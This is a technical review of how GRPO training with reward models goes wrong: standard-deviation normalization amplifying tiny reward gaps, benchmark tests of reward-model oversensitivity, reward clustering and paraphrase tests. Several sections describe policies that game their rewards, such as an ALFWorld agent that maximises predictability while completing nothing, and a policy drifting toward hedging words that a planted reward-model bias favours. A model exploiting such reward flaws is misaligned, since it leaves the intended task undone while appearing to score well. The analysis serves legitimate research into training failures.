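*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) ran that test with language models acting as agents in the text game ALFWorld. The agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task and gets 10 points for success and 0 for failure. Because success is rare early on, Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, the agent earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These rewards total at most 0.1 over a whole game, or 1% of the reward for success.

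That looks too small to matter, and in a group with both successes and failures it should be. But when all four attempts at a task fail, they differ only in the prediction reward and in a small penalty for invalid actions. Write λ for the weight on the prediction reward (0.1 here) and $s_i$ for what attempt *i* earned before weighting. If the penalty differences are negligible, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

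Normalization divides out the prediction reward's weight, so lowering the weight doesn't weaken the reward's effect until other differences outweigh it. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success fell to 1% or less each time. The software normalized rewards across all the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values, which allowed larger advantages than a group of four values could produce. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached between 5 and 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

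These are the main results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Divides by standard deviation | Success late in training | Success in 140 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction, all-failure groups dropped | Yes | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Task and prediction | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Task only | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |

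The collapsed agent predicted its next observation perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed nothing. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle: if animals try to minimize surprise, why don't they find a dark room and stay there? Wang describes a loop in which the agent drifts toward familiar situations, succeeds less often, and so produces more groups of failures in which only predictability counts. Switching off the division after the collapse did not help the agent recover, and success stayed at zero in all 11 later evaluations.

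Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed, as did the 4-billion-parameter model in a simulated online shop. Its success rate in the shop was 60.4% without the prediction reward, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with it but without dividing by the standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimization, which doesn't divide by a within-group standard deviation, didn't collapse in ALFWorld with the same prediction reward and ended at 37.5%.

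The comparison between 1.0% and 51.6% is strong evidence because only one setting changed, and the difference is far larger than the variation between ordinary runs. Wang also registered predictions in advance. But most of the 74 training runs used a single random seed, and all the main comparisons used one family of models. The failures were equal only in that none completed the task. Some may have come closer than others, although the prediction reward didn't measure that. The prediction reward was also hand-written and easy for an agent to game, whereas a learned reward model's bias might be harder to find and exploit.

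Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse on school math problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus up to 0.3 for length. Among wrong answers, the shortest scored highest, which gave it what Yu calls a "phantom advantage". Over four runs, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% after 40 training steps, and the answers ended up only a few tokens long. Dropping the groups whose answers were all right or all wrong kept accuracy at 75%. Keeping those groups but removing the standard deviation also prevented the collapse, with accuracy at 72% in a single run.

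Yu blames the groups in which every answer was wrong. But the filter also removed groups in which every answer was right, where the length penalty favors shorter solutions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each kind of group contributed. A comparison that dropped only the all-correct groups would help test whether irrelevant differences affect training more as a policy improves.

Accuracy also depended on which feature the reward favored. It was 74% after 40 steps when the longest wrong answers scored highest, and about 74% when the reward favored wrong answers in the expected format. Each figure comes from one short run, but they suggest that amplified score differences reduce accuracy mainly when the favored feature interferes with solving the problem. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to one opening phrase may therefore make a policy repetitive without making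 it less accurate.

### Systematic gaps and random noise

Random errors in scores do less lasting damage than consistent gaps. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the expected push of a GRPO update without the standard deviation when a prompt has two kinds of answer. If the policy gives the first kind with probability *h*, and the average rewards are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the push toward the first kind is proportional to

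$$h(1-h)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Noise that affects both kinds of response equally leaves their average scores equal, so it adds nothing to the expected push. A consistent gap pushes the same way at every update, so its total effect grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the total from independent noise grows with the square root of that number. If the noise in each update is ten times as large as the constant push, the two totals are about equal after 100 updates. After 10,000 updates, the total from the constant push is about ten times the total from the noise.

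In an experiment from the same paper, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles in which it could claim, without proof, that a statement followed from the given rules. This claim always earned a fixed reward, even when it was false. When it was false, the honest answer earned a random reward that averaged 5% less. Although individual rewards varied by far more than 5%, the model ended up giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time in all four runs. The gap was only one cause, because the training set also contained puzzles where the claim was true, and learning from those also pushed the model toward making the claim.

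Noise still hurts performance. In one of the ALFWorld runs, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. The success rate fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any added reward, but it never got stuck at zero. No behavior reliably earned the random reward, so the policy had none to settle on.

Other experiments found less harm. Flipping 10% of the image comparisons in *Pref-GRPO* lowered the score from 69.5 to 67.9. Yu flipped about 15% of the right-or-wrong verdicts on math problems, while also filtering out groups with uniform verdicts, and saw no loss of accuracy in one run. The harm was probably smaller because these groups still contained plenty of real information, whereas Wang's groups of failures gave GRPO little besides noise to amplify.

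A reward model's preferences among equally good responses could also be fixed for each response but follow no pattern across prompts. The policy might then lose variety on each training prompt, but it would have no general habit to learn, unlike when the reward model consistently prefers length or eloquence.

### Collapse with exactly equal rewards

Making the scores of equally good responses identical wouldn't guarantee variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and trains on average reward alone. If outcome *i* has probability $p_i$ and advantage $a_i$, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

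$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the update weights that advantage by each outcome's probability. While the advantage is positive, the more common outcome is reinforced more, which increases its lead and makes its next gain larger still.

Suppose "red" starts at 30%, "green" at 20% and wrong answers at 50%, with a reward of 1 for either correct color and 0 for anything else. "Red" starts out 1.5 times as common as "green". Solving the equation numerically shows that "red" is nearly 5 times as common by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%.

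Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, but in this example the drift slows sharply once most answers are right. A correct answer's advantage is its distance above the average reward, which shrinks as the average approaches 1. Reducing wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% takes several times as long as all the training before it, and raises the ratio to about 13. A training run could easily stop before then.

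They also trained policies on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO concentrated the policy on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group spread the policy over all four. In theory, this correction makes an outcome's probability proportional to its reward, which would also reduce the effect of oversensitivity. Scores of 1.03 and 1.00 would lead to odds of 1.03 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 at the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.05. But the correction would also let wrong answers with positive scores keep some probability, and it requires deciding which responses count as the same outcome, which is hard when the responses are essays rather than squares on a grid.

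A KL penalty pulls the odds between equally rewarded answers back toward their starting values. In Dymetman's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards, as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with the wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of the right ones unchanged. If the only right answers start at 10%, 22% and 18%, they approach 20%, 44% and 36%.

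Real policies may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and then a small β can favor collapse. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the same example. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the three right answers in their original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The repetitive policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.06, because its extra 5 percentage points of correctness then outweigh its larger KL penalty.

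Repetitive answers after training aren't enough to show that a reward model is oversensitive, because a policy can also come to repeat itself when rewards are equal. With equal rewards, the answer that was most common at the start tends to become dominant, while an oversensitive reward model can make a rare answer dominant by scoring it higher. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by training several starting models whose most common answers differ against the same reward model, and checking whether they converge on the same answers.

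## Benchmark tests of reward models and of grouped scores

On short questions with several correct answers, four popular reward models nearly always score correct answers above incorrect ones, but they also give clearly different scores to more than half of the pairs of answers that the test treats as equally good. Reward clustering, the grouping method from *Discretizing Reward Models*, reduces this oversensitivity in all four models but also loses some real distinctions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because some of the published figures conflict. Tests using responses reworded without changing their meaning provide separate evidence that reward models react to differences that shouldn't matter.

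### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of the categories, including math and safety, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model gets a point for scoring the correct one highest. For the sixth category, Ties, Malik and colleagues created 102 prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked the answers manually. Each of these prompts has at least one correct answer and at least three incorrect ones.

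Each Ties prompt tests a reward model on accuracy and margin. The model passes on accuracy if it scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one. It passes on margin if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* reports that accuracy makes up 60% of the Ties score and margin 40%.

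The accuracy test is strict. A prompt with seven correct answers and three incorrect ones has 21 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and misordering one pair is enough to fail the test.

A reward model can pass the margin test even if its scores for correct answers differ widely, as long as the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5 and 3.1, and the incorrect answer "brown" scores 1. The reward model passes because "red" and "green" are 1.9 apart, while "green" is 2.1 above "brown". Malik and colleagues designed the test around their concern about diversity. But even with a reward model that passes, GRPO still pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring responses when all the sampled responses are correct.

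The margin test and specificity can also rank reward models differently. Suppose a reward model scores the seven correct colors at equal intervals from 3.1 to 5, and "brown" at 1. It passes the margin test, but with a tolerance of 10% of the full range, only 6 of the 21 pairs of correct colors count as tied. Another reward model scores six of the correct colors at 5 and the seventh at 2.9. It fails the margin test, although 15 of the 21 pairs are tied.

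The Ties subset has little influence on a reward model's overall score. RewardBench 2 takes an unweighted average of its six categories, so Ties counts for one sixth. *Discretizing Reward Models* incorrectly puts the share at 1/16, which is close to the share of the margin test alone (40% of one sixth, or 1/15). A reward model could fail the margin test on every prompt and still score 93% overall. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the subset as unsuited to its evaluation setting and uses the other 1,763 prompts.

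Ties scores vary more than overall scores do. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score in the tests by Malik and colleagues, at 84.1, and scored 81.2 on Ties. A smaller model from the same series scored 75.5 overall and 67.4 on Ties. Training data also seems to matter. The researchers' own reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on one dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. Combining the datasets helped much less with other base models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the Ties score from 71.1 to 76.4. Ties scores combine accuracy and margin, so a low score can reflect misranking as well as oversensitivity.

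Malik and colleagues also treat tied grades as a defect in language models that grade responses from 1 to 10. In the other five categories, such a model gets only partial credit when the correct response ties for the top grade.

### Four reward models at a 10% tolerance

Viswanathan and colleagues used the Ties prompts to measure discriminative ability and specificity in Skywork V1, Skywork V2, GRM and ArmoRM. They assumed that all correct answers to a prompt were equally good and all incorrect ones equally bad. They chose a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's score spread because it gave the raw scores their best results in most settings, so the choice doesn't obviously disadvantage raw scores.

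Discriminative ability ranged from 93.3% for ArmoRM to 99.2% for Skywork V1. Specificity ranged from 35.4% for ArmoRM to 45.2% for Skywork V2, so the four reward models separated 55% to 65% of the equal pairs by more than the tolerance. If the spread is the highest score minus the lowest, ten scores scattered at random would have a specificity of about 15%. The reward models therefore group equal answers to some extent.

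The margin test gives more specific evidence about correct answers. Skywork V1 passed the accuracy test on 99.0% of prompts but the margin test on only 52.0%. So on nearly half the prompts, it ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the score gap among correct answers was at least as large as the gap between them and the incorrect ones. This result doesn't depend on the choice of tolerance or on whether incorrect answers are equally bad.

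### How reward clustering works

Reward clustering changes only the output of a trained reward model. For each prompt, it groups responses whose scores are probably close, then replaces each response's score with the rank of its group. Developers don't need to retrain the reward model or know where the true levels of quality lie.

The method first estimates how uncertain each score is, using a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. It scores each response four times, each time with a different random 2% of the network's internal units switched off. The standard deviation of the four scores is the uncertainty estimate.

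Next, the method calculates the probability that the two scores in each pair lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other, treating each score as a normal distribution around its estimated value. If *m* is the gap between the two scores and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are their standard deviations, the probability is

$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{v}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-m}{v}\right), \qquad v=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

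For Skywork V1 and V2, Δ is 10 and the probability must exceed 0.8. If both standard deviations are 3, *v* is about 4.24, and two scores can merge when they are less than about 6.4 apart. Scores 4 apart can therefore merge, with a probability of 0.92, but scores 8 apart can't, because their probability is only 0.68.

The method then builds groups by complete-linkage clustering, which prevents long chains by requiring every pair in a group to pass the cut-off. If three responses score 0, 4 and 8, each neighboring pair could merge, but 0 and 8 are too far apart to share a group. The response that scored 4 therefore joins one neighbor and is a full rank away from the other.

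Finally, the method orders the groups by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards. The top group's reward is therefore one higher than the next group's, whether the raw gap between them was 7 or 30.

The grouping depends heavily on the uncertainty estimates, as seven names from the Wimbledon example illustrate. Skywork V1 scored five correct names at −1.3, −1.7, −8.2, −15.4 and −19.3, and two incorrect names at −18.8 and −21.9. If every standard deviation is 3, the method forms four groups, and the correct name at −19.3 shares the lowest group with both incorrect names. This tie removes one misranking, because the raw scores put that name below the incorrect name at −18.8, but it also removes the correct ranking of that name above the incorrect name at −21.9. Among the correct names, only those at −1.3 and −1.7 are tied.

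If every standard deviation is 1, scores up to 8.8 apart can merge, and the method forms just two groups. The top group contains three correct names, and the bottom group contains the other two correct names and both incorrect ones. The method then ties more of the equal pairs (5 of 11 instead of 2) but separates fewer of the unequal pairs (6 of 10 instead of 8).

The rule requires confidence that two scores are close, so greater uncertainty makes merging harder, even though uncertain scores are also harder to tell apart. With Δ at 10 and a cut-off of 0.8, even two identical scores are not merged once their standard deviations exceed about 5.5.

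Viswanathan and colleagues found that clustering, with its extra passes, increased the running time of GRPO by an average of 15% on machines with eight H100 chips.

### Raw and clustered scores compared

*Discretizing Reward Models* compares clustering with three simpler ways of processing scores. Clipping limits the most extreme 20% of scores. Ensembling averages the scores from four dropout passes. A median split gives every response above the prompt's median score a 1 and the rest a 0. Each cell below gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in percent.

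| Method | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 99.2 / 42.4 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 97.0 / 41.4 | 93.3 / 35.4 |
| Clipping | 99.0 / 44.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 33.1 |
| Ensembling | 99.2 / 42.2 | 98.1 / 44.2 | 94.7 / 32.0 | 93.6 / 34.8 |
| Median split | 67.6 / 60.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 |
| Clustering | 97.4 / 52.5 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

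Clustering has the highest average of the two measures for every reward model. The gain over raw scores is large for GRM (69.2 to 80.6) and moderate for ArmoRM (64.4 to 70.7) and Skywork V1 (70.8 to 74.9). The gain for Skywork V2 is only 1.5 points (71.7 to 73.2), which is weak evidence on its own because the reported standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.9.

These gains hold across a range of weightings of the two measures. For Skywork V2, GRM and ArmoRM, clustering stays ahead of raw scores until discriminative ability gets a little over 70% of the weight. For Skywork V1, the break-even point is 85%.

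Ensembling barely changes the results for three of the reward models, which fits the view that their score gaps are consistent preferences and not random noise. For GRM it makes both measures worse, which suggests that switching off 2% of the model's units distorts its scores. This is a concern for clustering, which uses the same passes to estimate uncertainty.

Clipping also lowers GRM's specificity. The rescaling may be partly responsible, because clipping a very low score reduces the spread, which in turn reduces the tolerance.

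Results on the benchmark's own tests are less favorable to clustering. Each cell in this table gives the share of Ties prompts on which the reward model passed the accuracy test, followed by the share on which it passed the margin test.

| Method | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 99.0 / 52.0 | 88.2 / 46.1 | 83.3 / 44.1 | 68.6 / 20.6 |
| Clipping | 96.1 / 56.9 | 88.2 / 51.0 | 63.7 / 16.7 | 62.8 / 27.5 |
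| Ensembling | 97.1 / 50.0 | 89.2 / 44.1 | 71.6 / 14.7 | 69.6 / 19.6 |
| Median split | 2.9 / 86.3 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 78.4 | 2.9 / 68.6 |
| Clustering | 74.5 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 35.3 / 59.8 | 36.3 / 54.9 |

With clustering, accuracy falls from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Most of the drop is probably due to ties. If the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one are in the same group, the reward model fails the whole prompt, even if it separates every other pair. Skywork V1 can therefore lose less than 2 points of discriminative ability and still fail on about 25 more prompts.

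These ties do less harm in training than reversals would, but GRM's are common enough to matter. After clustering, GRM fails to separate at least one correct answer from an incorrect one on almost two thirds of the prompts, and a policy that gives those answers gets no signal to prefer the correct one.

### A problem with the margin figures

The margin figures in the table don't fit the test as *Discretizing Reward Models* describes it. A reward model passes on a prompt if the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one by more than the gap among correct answers. That gap is never negative, so a reward model that passes a prompt on margin must also pass it on accuracy. Yet clustered GRM scores pass on margin for 59.8% of prompts and on accuracy for only 35.3%. For the median split of Skywork V1's scores, the figures are 86.3% and 2.9%.

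One possible explanation is that the scoring software counts equal gaps as a pass. If all the correct answers and an incorrect one are in the same group, both gaps are zero. Under that rule, even a reward model that gave every answer the same score would always pass the margin test.

Viswanathan and colleagues report that clustering improved the margin for three of the four reward models. As the test is described, GRM could pass it on at most 35.3% of prompts after clustering, which would be a decline from 44.1%. ArmoRM could pass it on at most 36.3%, which might still be an improvement on 20.6%. Skywork V2, the one model whose margin did not improve, is also the only one whose median-split margin equals its accuracy, which the stated rule allows. The software may have scored it differently from the others.

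The median-split results also suggest what the specificity figures measure. With only two possible scores, a reward model can pass the margin test only if all the correct answers are in the same half. Skywork V1 passed on 86.3% of prompts, so correct answers must usually make up no more than about half of the list, and probably much less. If three correct answers and nine incorrect ones are in perfect order, a median split separates 18 of the 27 unequal pairs (67%), which matches the reported discriminative ability. It ties 21 of the 39 equal pairs (54%), which is not far from the reported specificity of 60.4%.

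In that example, 36 of the 39 equal pairs consist of two incorrect answers. If the real prompts are similar, the specificity figures mostly reflect how reward models score incorrect answers, which may differ in quality. Reporting specificity separately for correct and incorrect answers would show how much of the measured oversensitivity is real.

### Tuning, dropout and a conflicting table

Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and the probability cut-off using 13 prompts that they wrote by hand and labeled with groups of equally good responses. They rightly kept these separate from the 102 test prompts, but 13 is few for choosing two settings per reward model. The raw scores had only one setting, the tolerance, which was the same for all four reward models. Some of clustering's advantage may come from this extra tuning.

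A single Δ for all prompts can also be badly wrong for some of them. ArmoRM's Δ is 0.08, but its highest and lowest scores in the Wimbledon example are only 0.053 apart. Unless the estimated standard deviations are above roughly 0.023, clustering would put all eight names, correct and incorrect, into one group.

The theory behind Monte Carlo dropout applies to networks trained with dropout, but developers usually train reward models without it. According to the paper, its uncertainty estimates are therefore inexact but useful in practice. Even an exact estimate wouldn't identify oversensitivity directly. A reward model can score longer answers higher with very little uncertainty. Its scores for a short and a long answer would then hardly change under dropout, and the method would merge them only if the gap was small compared with Δ.

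An appendix to the paper tests how many dropout passes the method needs, using Skywork V1. Specificity is between 43.3% and 43.6% with 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes. Three or four passes may be enough, or the uncertainty estimates may have little effect on which scores merge. If they have little effect, merging all scores within a fixed distance would work about as well and use less compute, but none of the paper's baselines merges scores this way.

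The same appendix conflicts with the main results. For clustered Skywork V1 scores with four passes, which it marks as the default, it reports a specificity of 43.6% and an average of 70.9. The main table reports 52.5% and 74.9 for the same reward model and number of passes. Raw scores have a specificity of 42.4% and an average of 70.8, so by the appendix figures, clustering barely improves Skywork V1's results. A different Δ or cut-off might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the GRM and ArmoRM results are better evidence for clustering than the Skywork V1 result.

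### Rewording tests

Rewording tests check whether a reward model gives about the same score to a response and its paraphrase, as it should for responses of any length. These tests don't need a list of correct answers, as the Ties subset does, and they aren't limited to short factual questions, which are an unusual kind of prompt.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of better and worse responses from the original RewardBench and altered them in 28 ways. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitated ordinary variation, including typos, automatic translation into Spanish and back, and paraphrases by a language model. A third set, which included renaming the variables in a computer program, applied to particular subjects. Wu and colleagues tested three language models that pick the better response and seven reward models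 that output scores, including four from the Skywork and GRM families.

The main measure was how often each model still scored the better response higher. Focusing on rankings instead of scores made sense because putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, which could justify a slightly lower score. Putting the same quotation marks around both responses, however, shouldn't change their order.

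All ten models lost accuracy, and in many cases they did worse than random guessing. The more adversarial changes usually caused the largest drops, but ordinary ones caused large drops too. The reward model with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

In the original benchmark's math problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Scores for correct solutions fell and scores for incorrect ones rose, although the mathematics hadn't changed, so the reward models had apparently learned to give boxed answers higher scores.

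These accuracy drops understate oversensitivity. Suppose the better of two responses scores 2 points higher. Rewording reverses the order only if it shrinks the gap by more than 2 points, so a 1.5-point shift would leave accuracy unchanged but still affect training. Wu and colleagues found that some changes to the text left most rankings intact but altered the scores drastically, and they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the effect of this brittleness.

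The results also include problems other than oversensitivity. Some of the 28 changes add jailbreak instructions to a prompt or tell the reward model to ignore part of it, and failures on these may just come from misinterpreting the request. Paraphrasing comes closest to testing whether equally good responses get equal scores, but a language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample for changes in meaning.

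*reWordBench* also tests a remedy that resembles training on tied pairs. For each response *y* in the training data, a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and the researchers added a penalty for scoring the two differently. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-q\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where *q* is the quality rating in the training data and α, set to 10, is the weight of the penalty. The table compares this reward model with one trained in the standard way on the same data. Each cell gives the standard model's result first.

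| Type of prompt | Original accuracy | Average drop over all changes | Drop after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 90.5% | 15.3 / 7.9 points | 5.0 / 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 66.4% | 16.6 / 8.7 points | 6.6 / 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 9.2 / 5.8 points | 11.8 / 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 84.9% | 20.7 / 15.8 points | 4.9 / 5.5 points |

The penalty made the reward model more stable under changes that it hadn't seen in training, such as typos and altered formats, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. On safety prompts, this loss outweighed the gain in stability, and accuracy on the altered pairs was slightly lower than for the standard model (73.1% against 75.3%). On difficult chat prompts, the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing barely changed, even though the penalty targeted paraphrases.

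*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the same tests to reward models built on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and also reports that minor edits greatly reduce their accuracy. Neither paper reports specificity. Researchers could calculate it from the same material by counting how often a response and its paraphrase get scores within a set tolerance of each other. This would extend the measurement to long, open-ended responses, for which nobody can write a list of correct answers.

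## Training runs with raw and grouped scores

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, policies trained on clustered scores beat policies trained on raw scores in 10 of 24 comparisons and never did worse by the paper's own criterion. A separate experiment with a deliberately faulty reward model shows that score gaps between equally correct responses can harm a policy. It is less clear that lower oversensitivity explains the gains with ordinary reward models. On a competition mathematics test, a stronger KL penalty helped more than clustering did for three of the four reward models.

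### A planted preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues first built reward models with a fault they had chosen. The main goal was to follow precise instructions that a program can check. The secondary goal was to sound non-committal by using words like "possibly" and "maybe" and avoiding words like "very" and "absolutely".

The researchers generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and sorted them by whether they solved the task and whether they hedged. They then made two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the preferred response was correct and the rejected one was incorrect, but both had the same tone. In the second, the preferred response was hedged and the rejected one was confident, but both were correct or both were incorrect. The researchers trained one reward model on a mixture of 90% first-kind pairs and 10% second-kind pairs, and another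 on an 80/20 mixture. If correctness is all that matters, any score gap that a reward model learns from the second kind is oversensitivity.

A 20% share of the pairs can make hedging worth much more than 20% of the reward. The labels never contradict each other, so no split vote limits either score gap. Take a simplified reward model that gives *c* points for being correct and *h* points for hedging, with both starting at zero. For the 80/20 mixture, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

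$$-0.8\log\sigma(c) - 0.2\log\sigma(h)$$

Gradient descent with small steps raises *c* faster at first, but the gradient of *c* also shrinks sooner. When *c* reaches 3, *h* is about 1.6, so hedging is worth more than half as much as being correct. With the 90/10 mixture, *h* is only about 0.9 when *c* reaches 3. A real reward model might reward hedging even more, because a few telltale words are easier to detect than a correct answer.

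The researchers trained policies against both reward models, with three runs per setting. On raw scores, correctness improved at first and then declined. With the 80/20 mixture, the policy used more and more hedging words as it became less correct. With the 90/10 mixture, correctness also declined, but the hedging didn't become blatant. Clustering preserved correctness, though hedging increased modestly.

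One test prompt is a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of. At step 32, the policy trained on raw scores answered that it was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, its answer began "You could be a Casino possibly" and repeatedly used "possibly due to" in its explanations. The policy trained on clustered scores answered "I am a Casino" at step 32. At step 64 it added that casinos are hard to leave because of the potential for financial loss, and it gave the same answer at step 112.

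If the sampled responses to the riddle had all fallen into one cluster, the prompt would no longer have pushed the policy toward more hedging, so one would expect an unchanged answer. The final answer still contained a little hedging, so clustering didn't remove the preference completely.

Clipping extreme scores worked well with the 90/10 mixture and very badly with the 80/20 one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the hedging reward is large, clipping reduces the reward for correctness instead. This is plausible, since clipping shrinks the largest gaps and leaves small ones unchanged, but they didn't test it.

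### What the planted fault can show

The hedging experiment is good evidence that a consistent preference between equally correct responses can harm a policy. The researchers knew which preference they had planted, and the policy moved toward it. But they didn't compare these runs with runs that used a reward model trained only on the correctness pairs, so some of the decline in correctness could come from other faults in the reward models. This is especially true of the 90/10 mixture, where hedging never became excessive.

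The experiment also produced misranking, which is a different error from oversensitivity. An answer with one "possibly" may be as good as an answer without it, but an answer with "possibly" in every clause is worse, and a reward model that prefers it is ranking the answers wrongly. The reward model seems to have learned a general preference for hedging from pairs of equally correct answers, then applied it to responses that hedged more than any in those pairs.

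This probably makes timing important for clustering. Early in training, a hedged answer and a plain one may score close enough to share a cluster, which removes the incentive to hedge. If the policy ever produced answers with ten hedges, those might score so far above plain ones that clustering would separate the two and rank the hedged answers a full place higher.

Ordinary reward models may have weaker preferences than the planted one, or many small preferences that partly cancel. In the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied, the ratio of points for eloquence to points for harmlessness was 0.39. The simplified calculation above gives ratios of about 0.31 for the 90/10 mixture and 0.53 for the 80/20 mixture. The methods are very different, but the planted preference doesn't seem absurdly strong by comparison.

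### Training with four existing reward models

The second set of runs used the same four reward models as the benchmark tests: Skywork V1, Skywork V2, GRM and ArmoRM. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was again the starting model. Half of the 60,000 training prompts came from datasets of mathematics problems and checkable instructions, and the other half from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training used only the reward models' scores, not the results of automatic checks.

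Viswanathan and colleagues trained with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. They used two KL penalties (β = 0.01 and 0.05) and three random seeds for each combination, for 48 runs in total. They tested the policies on three benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (precise instructions). Before training, the model scored 77.3 on GSM8K, 47.2 on MATH and 77.5 on IFEval.

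These are the MATH results, with the mean and standard deviation over three runs:

| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

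The best policy gained 5.4 points over the starting model, compared with 4.7 for the policy trained on raw scores from the same reward model. Clustering helped most where training on raw scores made the policy worse than the starting model. With GRM at the low penalty, training on raw scores lowered the MATH score from 47.2 to 39.5, while training on clustered scores lowered it only to 45.9. With ArmoRM at the higher penalty, clustering raised the result from 20.8 to 45.1, which is still below the starting score, so a developer who had only ArmoRM and cared only about MATH would have done better not to train.

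Training with raw scores also hurt performance on the other benchmarks. At the higher penalty, the average over the four reward models fell from more than 77 before training to below 65 on both GSM8K and IFEval. The standard deviations of these averages are large (36.1 and 21.3), so a few failed runs probably account for much of the drop.

A program can check the answers in all three benchmarks, which makes the results easy to trust. But developers mostly need reward models for requests like those in WildChat, and the benchmark results don't show whether clustering improved the answers to such requests. The benchmarks also don't measure variety, which theory predicts oversensitivity will harm most directly.

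### How much the count shows

The 24 comparisons cover four reward models, two penalties and three benchmarks. In the paper, two results count as different if their ranges, one standard deviation either side of the mean, don't overlap. By that rule, clustering was better in 10 comparisons and indistinguishable from raw scores in the other 14. In a comment on the paper, Viswanathan wrote that clustering "either maintains or improves" how well each reward model works for training.

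Ten wins and no losses are very unlikely to be luck. If clustering had no effect and the results were normally distributed, about 8% of comparisons between two sets of three runs would pass this test, half in each direction. Among 24 comparisons, that would mean roughly one win and one loss. However, the comparisons aren't independent. They come from only eight pairs of training settings, and each policy was evaluated on all three tests, so a single bad policy can affect three comparisons.

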